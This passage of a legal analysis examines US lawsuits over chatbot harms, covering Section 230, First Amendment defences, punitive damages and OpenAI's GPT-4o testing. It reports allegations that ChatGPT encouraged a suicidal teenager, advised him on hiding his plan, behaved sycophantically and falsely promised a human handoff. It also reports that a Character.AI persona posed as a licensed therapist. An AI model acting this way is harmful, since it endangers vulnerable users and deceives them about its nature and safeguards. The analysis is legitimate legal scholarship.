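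The sycophancy claim is harder to separate from publishing because it concerns what the replies express. The claim that ChatGPT should have ended a long session is also vulnerable, given Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on session limits. For both claims, the families' safer argument is that OpenAI's model wrote the text.

### Which chatbot companies have used the defence

Character.AI did not claim Section 230 immunity in Garcia. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence was probably invalid for chatbots. *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (Bloomberg Government, October 2025) reported that no defendant in the chatbot cases had yet invoked the statute. The following month, OpenAI argued in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit that Section 230 barred their claims, according to an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss.

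| Case | Main defences reported | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia (Character.AI) | First Amendment; not a product | Not claimed |
| Raine (ChatGPT) | Causation; misuse; terms of use | Pleaded in November 2025 |
| Gavalas (Gemini) | Words and ideas cannot be a product hazard; First Amendment | Not mentioned in public summaries |
| Florida State University suits (ChatGPT) | No knowledge; no duty; First Amendment | Not mentioned in public summaries |
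| Tumbler Ridge suits (ChatGPT) | Cases belong in Canada; no duty | Not mentioned in public summaries |

MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) covers Google's arguments in Gavalas, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the widow's response to OpenAI's First Amendment defence in Florida. A summary can omit a secondary argument, so the last three rows do not prove that Google and OpenAI have given up claiming immunity.

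OpenAI's answer in Raine is also weak evidence that the company is confident in the Section 230 defence. Lawyers usually list every available defence in an answer because they may lose any that they omit. The judge does not have to rule on Section 230 until a party files a motion that depends on it.

The companies may have tactical reasons for holding back on Section 230. A bad ruling would help later plaintiffs, and the defence is hard to reconcile with their constitutional arguments. OpenAI would have to argue that the replies are other people's information to claim immunity, and that they are its own to claim protection as a speaker. It can argue both in the alternative, or rely on its users' right to receive information. But in *Anderson*, the Third Circuit reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, Section 230 did not protect them.

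Public reports up to early December 2026 show no court ruling on whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's replies. A February Daily Journal article by a lawyer for a plaintiff suing Google over such replies said no court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI. In July, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity when companies seek early dismissal.

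When Judge Schulman reaches the question in San Francisco, he will not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but he will have to consider decisions by California's appeals courts. Quinn Emanuel cites two that the parties could use, though neither concerned text that a model had written. *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023) helps the Raines because the court refused immunity for advertising algorithms that had allegedly made discriminatory decisions of their own. In *Six4Three v. Facebook* (2025), another panel applied Section 230 broadly.

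### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google for defamation in Delaware. He alleges that its AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things, in 22 outputs between August and October 2025. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026.

Adams's opinion does not mention Section 230. Google had assumed, for that motion only, that an AI output "can be defamatory", so she did not have to decide whether it can. She relied on ordinary defamation law and expressly took no position on whether claims like Starbuck's are viable. Her ruling therefore does not reject immunity for AI output, but it shows that a court can let such a claim proceed without treating the company as a mere carrier of other people's words.

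Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements. Starbuck relied partly on chatbot output stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on this output. Adams let the allegation stand because it was at least possible that the chatbot could count its users and had done so correctly. She treated its alleged admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him in the same way.

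That was generous to Starbuck, since chatbots often invent facts about themselves. In Delaware, a complaint needs only to show that the plaintiff could conceivably win, while a federal judge would require the allegation to be plausible. A chatbot's admission is unlikely to help families much in San Jose or San Francisco, and it would need much better support at trial in any court.

Starbuck's letters to Google may be more useful to other plaintiffs. He says he wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the outputs he is suing over. As a public figure, he must prove that the people responsible knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Adams held that the letters could support an allegation of such knowledge or recklessness, even though they went to Google's lawyers and not its engineers. Jane Doe's message to OpenAI about her former boyfriend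 could similarly support her negligence case, where she has to prove less about the company's state of mind.

Google also relied on its warnings that the AI can make mistakes. Similar warnings helped OpenAI defeat the radio host's defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*, but only after discovery had established what the user saw. Adams did not have that evidence about Google's warnings and left the issue for later. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had previously sued Meta over its chatbot and later dropped the case.

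### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023 to exclude generative AI from the statute's protection. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It is weak evidence that Section 230 already covers AI output, though a company might argue that Congress would otherwise have no reason to exclude it. Bills often restate existing law to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to ones that never passed.

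The pending AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim. A judge would have trouble holding that Section 230 bars most claims that a later statute was written to allow. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed repealing Section 230 after a two-year delay. Repeal would settle the question for chatbots, but it would also remove protection from every website that carries users' posts. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

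## Whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says

The First Amendment restrains the government, but it matters in these suits between private parties because a court that orders a company to pay damages for words is using state power to penalise those words. The US Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it threw out a $500,000 libel award to an Alabama city official. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a father had won millions of dollars from church members who picketed near his son's military funeral. An appeals court set the award aside, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision because the picketers had been speaking about public issues in a public place.

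If a free speech defence succeeds, the claim fails no matter how bad the replies in the transcript are. Congress could not repeal this protection, although it could repeal the immunity in Section 230. But a chatbot company first has to explain whose speech the damages would penalise.

### Whose speech it would be

A company could argue that it speaks through its model, that the output is speech even if no human spoke it, or that users have a right to receive it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, makes the first argument most fully in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), submitted to the court in *Garcia*. Developers choose the training text, reward some kinds of answer and adjust the model until it writes as they want. FIRE compares these choices with those in *Hurley* (1995), where the Supreme Court held that the organisers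 of a Boston parade were expressing themselves by choosing who could march.

If a company trains its chatbot to refuse racist jokes, the refusals express the company's view. A single reply is much harder to treat as the company's expression, because nobody at Character Technologies chose the words that the Daenerys character sent to Sewell Setzer. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue in *Speech Certainty* (2025) that people speak only when they know what they are saying, which would rule out nearly everything a language model writes. That test may be too strict, since a composer who leaves some notes to chance is still an artist. But the composer wants the audience to hear whatever comes out, and Character Technologies would presumably have stopped this reply if it had foreseen it.

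A company that claims to be the speaker of its chatbot's output must also accept the worst lines in a transcript as its own words. Goldman suggests the defendants in Garcia may have avoided this claim so they could still deny being publishers in, say, a defamation suit.

A company can avoid that problem by arguing that words are speech whoever or whatever produced them. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". Goldman thinks the point is beyond dispute, because speech means stringing words together.

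Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when ChatGPT produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating anything. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument in a brief supporting Garcia, adding that copyright law already denies protection to works without a human author. The copyright comparison is weak because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment limits government censorship. A state cannot ban *Hamlet*, for example, just because nobody owns it. Salib's argument is harder to answer, and the best reply is that the First Amendment also protects the people who read the text.

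National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes Character Technologies' argument that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". The company has a good precedent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the First Amendment rights of Americans who wanted to read the propaganda, even though the foreign governments behind it had no such rights to assert. Families can answer that human beings wrote the propaganda, and that the Court said in a 1976 case about pharmacists' advertising that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker".

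Readers' right to receive information still seems the soundest basis for protecting a chatbot's output. FIRE asks whether a state could forbid chatbots to criticise officials, or make them omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from answers to students. Any acceptable rule has to prevent both, and protecting readers' rights can do that without requiring courts to pretend that a company meant every sentence its chatbot produced.

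Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, also starts from what listeners could lose. In *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), she observes that people constantly give one another bad advice and that the law rarely holds them liable, since a general duty of care would suppress much useful information. The exceptions mostly involve particular relationships, such as a doctor's with a patient. She is therefore wary of a broad duty for AI companies. Her caution makes sense for a chatbot that answers a stranger's tax question, but it is less persuasive for one that a teenager has confided in for months, because that is much closer to the relationships in which the law already imposes a duty of care.

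Goldman thinks the company should have won this point in Garcia, but even he is uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive content when the recipient was allegedly addicted to it and used it to harm himself.

### What Judge Conway decided in May 2025

On 24 January 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, the company argued that the suit would "impose liability for expressive content" and violate the rights of millions of users. Garcia answered that the company could not assert its users' rights and that its chatbot's output was not speech.

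Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that the company could assert whatever First Amendment right its users had to receive the chatbot's output. People can normally assert only their own rights in court, but sellers may often assert those of their customers. Conway cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which a beer vendor challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The same exception applied here because Garcia wanted to restrict what the company supplied to its users. In a footnote, Conway added that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights, citing a 1983 case about a talking cat called Blackie. FIRE and Goldman both complain that nobody had argued that chatbots have rights.

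The company still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it was. Its lawyers had compared Character.AI's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, and had likened conversations with them to conversations on social media. She wrote that the decision depended on how the output resembled those things, and that the lawyers had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

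Conway then turned to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to carry as the company's own expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether that would still be true if the company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool decide what was hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that example than like a rule a person had written.

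FIRE correctly objects that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the answer might be different. She was also discussing the removal of other people's posts, which is a poor guide to text that a model writes for one reader. Conway's reasoning is in tension with her ruling on users' rights. If the right belongs to the user, it is not obvious why a human must have made an expressive choice before the user can claim it.

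Conway held only that the company had not yet persuaded her that the chatbot's output is speech. The company could have tried again at summary judgment, with evidence about how Character.AI works. Many people took the order to mean more than that. *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (Courthouse News, 2025) has an inaccurate headline and quotes Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, calling this the first ruling "that AI chat is not speech". The Tech Justice Law Project, which also represented Garcia, lists among its takeaways that the First Amendment does not apply.

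Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a federal judge can grant this when a ruling involves a controlling and debatable question of law and an early answer might significantly speed up the case. FIRE argued that whether a model's output is speech is a pure question of law, and that early rulings on new technology tend to last. According to Mealey's *Family* (2025), Garcia's side conceded that the question might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential" but said answering it would do little to advance the case.

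Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reports that Conway rejected four outside briefs on the request for an immediate appeal, finding them unhelpful. She then denied the request in July. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations. She was probably right that the case would continue, since a claim about missing age checks could survive a ruling that the chatbot's replies were speech.

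The order does not bind other judges because it is a trial court's ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the case settled in January 2026 before an appeals court reviewed it.

### Songs, films and games blamed for deaths

AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a "mountain" of earlier decisions in the company's favour. They include:

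| Case | What the plaintiffs blamed | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zamora v. CBS* (1979) | Violence on television | Killing by a 15-year-old | Dismissed |
| *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981) | A television film | Assault on a nine-year-old | Broadcaster won |
| *McCollum v. CBS* (1988) | Ozzy Osbourne's songs | Suicide of a 19-year-old | Dismissed |
| *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997) | A Tupac Shakur album | Killing of a Texas state trooper | Record company won |
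| *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002) | A fighting game | Killing of a 13-year-old | Dismissed |

The judges worried mainly that liability would limit what the rest of the audience could see and hear. A broadcaster that had to pay whenever a programme affected one disturbed viewer might stop showing it to millions of others. The judge in *Davidson* predicted that only "the most bland, least controversial music" would remain on sale. Several of the courts also looked for incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), incitement means words that a speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and that are likely to produce it, and a song about despair falls far short of that standard.

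In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection and struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors. California had argued that games are different because the player takes part in the story. The Court responded that interactivity is nothing new, quoting appeals judge Richard Posner's remark that the better literature is, the more interactive it is. Posner meant that readers identify with the characters and quarrel with them, but a novel does not reply to its reader as a chatbot does.

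The California appeal court in *McCollum* drew a similar distinction when it explained why Osbourne was not liable, although the radio station in *Weirum*, which sent teenagers racing after a disc jockey, had been. Part of its reasoning was that Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and was not urging particular listeners to act in real time. ChatGPT composed its replies for Adam Raine minute by minute, which makes them more like the broadcast than the recorded songs. *Weirum* is also a useful precedent for the Raines because the state's Supreme Court held there that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

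*Moody* helps the companies less than it first appears to. The majority said it did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behaviour, giving them what they seem to want without regard to any independent standard. If plaintiffs can prove that GPT-4o was as sycophantic as they say, it resembled such a feed. OpenAI could answer that it publishes detailed standards for its models. That would help its free speech defence but hurt its case wherever a transcript departs from those standards.

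The decision most hostile to design claims is *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that video games were addictive. The plaintiffs argued that the companies could have fixed the defects without changing any content. The judge replied, in a passage FIRE quotes, that this was like forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers and claiming that the book's content was unchanged. The comparison works for features that make a game exciting, and an AI company could extend it to a chatbot character that ends each message with a question. It doesn't work for a missing age check, because an age check isn't part of the story.

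Goldman argued in 2025 that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. A month after Conway's order, however, the Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That decision would have strengthened Garcia's complaint about sexual role-play with a 14-year-old, though the Court did not approve age checks for every kind of conversation.

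### Manuals, crimes and professional advice

Plaintiffs can cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A man who had bought Paladin's manual for contract killers murdered three people, and their relatives sued the publisher. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, and Paladin later settled. For the purposes of its motion, Paladin had conceded that it knew and intended that criminals would use the manual. OpenAI will not concede that, so *Rice* is of limited use to a family that alleges carelessness.

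TLPC argues that a model's output is not speech because there is no human intent behind it. But if a court decides that the output is speech, the same lack of intent makes it hard for families to use exceptions such as incitement, which depend on what the speaker intended. The families would need evidence about the people at the company.

The First Amendment also does not protect speech that is part of a crime. The Massachusetts court rejected Michelle Carter's free speech defence to her conviction over her boyfriend's suicide because she committed the crime with her words. The Minnesota Supreme Court was more protective in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a case about a nurse who posed as a suicidal woman online and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the parts of a state law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it, which a person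 can do with words alone.

The Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Adam he did not owe his parents survival. If a California court followed the Minnesota decision, that statement would count as encouragement, and OpenAI could argue that the state may not punish it. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT advised Adam on keeping his plan hidden, which looks more like assistance. OpenAI could also use the Minnesota decision to challenge section 401(a) of California's Penal Code, because that section covers encouraging suicide as well as aiding it.

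Courts also routinely award damages for careless professional advice. A doctor who carelessly tells a patient to stop taking a drug can lose a malpractice suit, and a free speech defence will not help. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category, but it accepted that malpractice law is constitutional. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), Justice Byron White had suggested that someone practises a profession by taking a client's affairs in hand and exercising judgement about that client's individual needs. The alleged plan for Bowen Wan's epilepsy medicine fits that description better than a medical textbook does.

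OpenAI can object that ChatGPT has no licence and never claimed to have one. Character Technologies would have had more trouble making that argument, because Garcia alleged that one of the characters her son talked to was a "licensed CBT [cognitive behavioural therapy] therapist". It would be strange if a real therapist had to answer for such a conversation and a company whose chatbot imitated one did not. But courts still apply free speech limits to the regulation of therapy. In *Otto v. City of Boca Raton* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Florida, blocked two local bans on talk therapy intended to change minors' sexual orientation, because the therapy consisted of speech.

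### A reply to one person in crisis

FIRE compares a conversation with the Daenerys character to one with an actor dressed as her. The comparison is a good reason to call the output speech, but not to think the company should win. Suppose the actor had chatted with a boy for months, knew he was 14 and suicidal, and told him to come home as soon as possible when the boy spoke of dying. The actor's words would be speech, but a court might still hold him liable for them, as the Massachusetts court did with Carter.

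The concern that liability would deprive other people of speech is also weaker here. If CBS withdraws a programme, nobody can watch it, but ChatGPT can give a suicidal teenager a different answer without changing what other users get. Some of this concern remains, because a company cannot identify people in crisis perfectly and would answer some novelists and grieving people too cautiously. Novelists and grieving people have a right to read about death, and a damages rule that made companies refuse the whole subject would violate that right in practice.

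Judges could borrow a compromise from defamation law. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed private citizens to recover damages for false statements only if they proved at least negligence. Applied to chatbots, that rule would treat replies as speech. Families would keep their negligence claims but lose strict liability claims based on what a reply expressed. This seems better than protecting replies fully or not at all, because it would stop a state from banning opinions it dislikes while still making a company that ignored a 14-year-old's repeated talk of suicide defend its conduct.

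### The argument over the Florida State University shooting

The First Amendment is now at issue in the suits over the Florida State University shooting. Law360 reports that the widow of one of the victims told the federal court in autumn 2026 that the amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, and that OpenAI then asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) describes another federal suit, by a Pennsylvania woman whom the gunman injured. Public reports up to early December 2026 show no ruling on the free speech argument.

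OpenAI has a strong First Amendment defense for many of the alleged answers. Newspapers and criminologists discuss earlier school shootings and the publicity they attract, and a state could not make them pay damages because a killer read their work. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a federal appeals court threw out a jury's award against a magazine over the death of a teenager who tried a dangerous practice described in one of its articles. *Rice* shows that factual instructions can lose protection, but the publisher's conceded intent was central to that decision.

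The First Amendment defence is much weaker against Vandana Joshi's claim that OpenAI should have built a chatbot that alerts a human to a specific plan for imminent harm. ChatGPT could have given the same answers and still triggered an alert, so damages for the missing alert would not penalise anything it wrote. The same is true of the Tumbler Ridge families' claim that OpenAI should have called the police. OpenAI would have to defeat both claims mainly on other grounds, such as that it had no duty to act.

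Failure-to-warn claims are also fairly safe from a First Amendment defense. A judge who requires a warning compels a company to speak, which can also violate the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court said in *NIFLA* that it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible. A notice that long conversations can deepen a delusion should qualify if the evidence supports it, though the company would have a stronger objection if the research remained seriously disputed.

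### What a jury could still use the transcript to prove

A ruling that a chatbot's replies are protected would not keep the transcript out of the trial. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows prosecutors to use a defendant's words as evidence of motive or intent. By the same reasoning, a family could offer a protected reply as evidence for purposes other than proving that the reply itself was wrongful.

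| What the family wants to prove | Could the jury use the transcript for this if the replies were protected? |
|---|---|
| The user gave his age or wrote about suicide | Yes, because these are his own messages and nobody is seeking damages for them |
| The app had no working age check or alert | Yes, because the claim concerns what the company failed to build |
| The company knew of a danger | Yes, to the extent that the transcript shows it |
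| A promised safeguard did not exist | Yes, because a false promise about a product has little protection |
| A reply was wrongful because of the view it expressed | No, unless an exception applies |

Zane Shamblin's parents could therefore still use the alleged message about a handoff to a human, if it appeared and no human was available. Their complaint would concern a false statement of fact about ChatGPT, a product OpenAI sells, not an opinion on death.

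The jury would have more trouble with damages. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had won compensation for a civil rights boycott that was mostly peaceful but included some violence. The Supreme Court held that they could recover only for losses the violence had caused. A chatbot company could similarly argue that a missing age check injured nobody until the user read protected words. If a court accepted this, a family could prove the defect and still receive nothing for the death.

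*Food Lion v. ABC* (1999) gives that argument some support. Two television reporters lied to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and filmed there with hidden cameras. A federal appeals court held them liable for trespass and disloyalty but refused damages for the harm caused by the broadcast, which left Food Lion with two dollars. The companies will probably still cite the case, but a judge might well decline to extend it to a child's death, since Food Lion was trying to recover for what the public learned about its business.

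The judge could tell jurors to consider a reply for one purpose and ignore it for another, though few people could do that after reading the reply. In Raine, for instance, jurors might consider the alleged advice about hiding the plan as evidence that ChatGPT continued the conversation after a warning sign, but not as a wrong in itself.

If jurors award only a sum, and may have based it on protected replies, an appeals court can set the whole award aside. The family's lawyer would do better to ask jurors for separate answers on the age check, the missing alert and the replies, and for separate findings on what each one caused. Under *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), appeals judges in free speech cases must also examine the crucial evidence for themselves, so they would read the disputed exchanges rather than simply defer to the jury's view of them.

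## What the record shows about developers' knowledge

Adam Raine's transcript shows what he told ChatGPT, but not whether anyone at OpenAI learned of it. His parents can win a strict liability design claim without proving that anyone did. They need evidence of what the company knew to win most of their other claims and, above all, to win punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a plaintiff.

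### How much knowledge each claim requires

A family can win a negligence or failure-to-warn claim even if nobody at the company thought about the danger, as long as the company should have foreseen it or, under strict liability, could have discovered it.

To win punitive damages under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct by someone who consciously disregards other people's safety. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a case about a drunk driver, the California Supreme Court explained that proving conscious disregard requires showing that the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences of their conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them.

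To win punitive damages against a corporation, a plaintiff must show that an officer, director or managing agent had the required state of mind, or authorised or approved the conduct. *White v. Ultramar* (1999) limits managing agents to people with substantial authority over company policy. If a junior moderator at OpenAI had read Adam's messages and ignored them, Adam's parents could use that to prove negligence, but probably not to win punitive damages.

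The classic example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions, and managers went ahead although a fix would have cost a few dollars per car. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies need comparable evidence, meaning a dated result that senior people saw before they decided to launch or keep selling the product.

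The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025. According to TIME, the family's lawyers changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. To win punitive damages, they will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. TIME applies this requirement to the whole case, which is too broad because the design claim does not depend on it.

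### A general risk, a flawed model or a user in danger

An allegation that a company "knew ChatGPT was dangerous" could mean that people there knew that chatbots harm some users, that one model handled suicidal users badly, or that a particular user was about to hurt someone.

In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT "knowing the product would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis". If he proves this, the harm was foreseeable and OpenAI should probably have warned its users. That knowledge alone would not be enough for punitive damages, because a company can know about a general risk and still be working responsibly to reduce it. Carmakers, for example, know that some of their customers will die on the road.

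Evidence that OpenAI knew about a flaw in GPT-4o would be more damaging, because the company could have fixed or withdrawn the model. But the evidence has to show that OpenAI knew before the user was harmed, and many of the statements that plaintiffs quote were made afterwards.

Claims that a company should have intervened depend on what it knew about a particular person. Jane Doe has good evidence of what OpenAI knew about her former boyfriend, since she wrote to the company about him and it replied. OpenAI could have known that he was dangerous without knowing that GPT-4o was sycophantic or otherwise flawed, and vice versa.

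### Whether an unread flag counts as knowledge

OpenAI's staff could not read every worrying conversation. The company estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each person, reviewing them all would take 200,000 hours a week, the work of 5,000 full-time employees. Reviewing only the most serious 5 per cent of cases would take 250 full-time employees, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford.

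A flag that nobody read is weak evidence of actual knowledge. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a pension case, the US Supreme Court held that a man who received documents about his investments but did not read them lacked "actual knowledge" of their contents. The Court was interpreting a pension statute, but its reasoning also fits a company whose computers hold a warning that no employee has seen. The Court did not rule out using evidence of wilful blindness to prove actual knowledge, so OpenAI could not safely keep flags from its staff to avoid learning about them.

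In a negligence claim, the plaintiff only has to show what the company should have known. A flag from software that the company built to find this danger is strong evidence of that. *First Amended Complaint* cites OpenAI documentation that allegedly claims up to 99.8 per cent accuracy in detecting self-harm content. If the documentation does claim this, OpenAI can hardly argue that it thought the flags were meaningless.

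The Raines could also focus on the people who decided what a flag would do. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between automated systems, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software. If OpenAI's executives knew that the classifier was giving high scores to suicidal teenagers every day, and decided that a high score should trigger nothing, that would be a conscious decision about all those teenagers, even if no executive had heard of Adam. This seems the best argument for punitive damages when nobody read the flags. To prove it, the Raines would need the internal design documents, because they cannot establish who made the decision or why from the number of flags in Adam's conversations.

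### How strong the evidence is so far

| Kind of evidence | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o | The plaintiffs have yet to prove it |
| Public company statement | OpenAI's August 2025 post about safeguards weakening in long conversations | OpenAI published it after Adam's death and did not say when it had learned this |
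| Leaked document | A 2022 warning by Google's safety experts about life advice from AI | The public has seen only what journalists quoted |
| Sworn testimony | Former OpenAI directors in Elon Musk's suit against the company | The witnesses were mostly discussing other models and Altman's honesty |
| Judicial finding | None reported on what a chatbot company knew before a user came to harm | |

Plaintiffs can easily use a company's own statements against it, but the testimony from Musk's case against OpenAI is harder to use. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit structure, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. A family can generally rely on a transcript of that testimony only if the witness is unavailable and OpenAI had a similar reason to cross-examine the witness in that case. Otherwise the family's lawyers must call the witness again.

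According to Tech Justice Law, former OpenAI director Helen Toner testified that Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without review by the company's Deployment Safety Board, and former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that he lied to her about a model's safety review. Their testimony is useful evidence that OpenAI did not always follow its own procedures. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, testified about gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. This is less useful because courts generally do not let a party use someone's bad character to argue that he acted badly on a particular occasion. OpenAI has called Musk's suit a baseless attempt to derail a competitor. That may fairly describe Musk's motives, but it does not address Toner's or Murati's testimony.

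Discovery has so far added very little to the public record. The coordinated cases in San Francisco were on hold for months, and the parties in Garcia settled in January 2026, before the plaintiff's lawyers could show jurors the company's documents at trial. Protective orders typically require each side to return or destroy confidential material when a case ends, so the next family to sue may have to request the same documents. Companies can also withhold internal safety discussions that were genuine requests for legal advice, but not the test results that the lawyers discussed.

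Each settlement makes sense for the family, which gets money without the strain of a trial, but later plaintiffs and the public lose a chance to see documents that a trial could have made public. State governments may be better able to make such documents public. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states sent OpenAI a subpoena in June 2026. A subpoena lets the states demand documents before deciding whether to sue. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively". Florida has a further advantage because it sued in its own state court, where the Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids judges from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard.

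### The testing of GPT-4o

The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. When Altman, the chief executive, learned that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, he allegedly moved the launch to 13 May and cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. He also allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. If the Raines can prove this, they can easily show that a senior officer was involved.

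The public evidence for the rushed schedule comes mainly from press interviews with employees. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The Raines also cite an admission from OpenAI's preparedness team that testing was "squeezed". OpenAI told The Washington Post in July 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

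Michael Lines's lawyers make much the same allegations, and so does Florida, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The three complaints repeat the same press reports, so they are not independent sources. Lines's complaint also quotes a tester who called the shorter testing "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster", as though the tester meant GPT-4o. The tester was talking about a later model, o3, in a Financial Times article published in April 2025, almost a year after GPT-4o's launch.

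Even if the Raines prove the week-long schedule, it may have little to do with Adam's death. The preparedness team evaluates catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons, and another two months of those tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would respond to a depressed teenager. The Raines need to show which tests OpenAI dropped and that one of them would probably have exposed the problem. Eleven months passed between the launch and Adam's death, so what OpenAI learned from real conversations in that time could matter more than the testing schedule.

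The Raines make a better argument when they infer that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. GPT-4o achieved a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time. It scored 73.5 per cent in conversations with several exchanges, according to figures OpenAI published in August 2025 with its results for GPT-5. The inference is reasonable, although the conversations were different test material and may have been harder for reasons other than their length.

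Internal records should show when OpenAI first ran the longer test. If OpenAI had the 73.5 per cent result before April 2025 and left GPT-4o available to teenagers, the Raines would have evidence close to Ford's crash tests. If it first ran the test that summer, they could argue only that it was negligent not to do so earlier.

### The written rules on self-harm

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, so the parties can agree on their wording and dates. In its July 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with its first Model Spec, which told the model to make users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved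 suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

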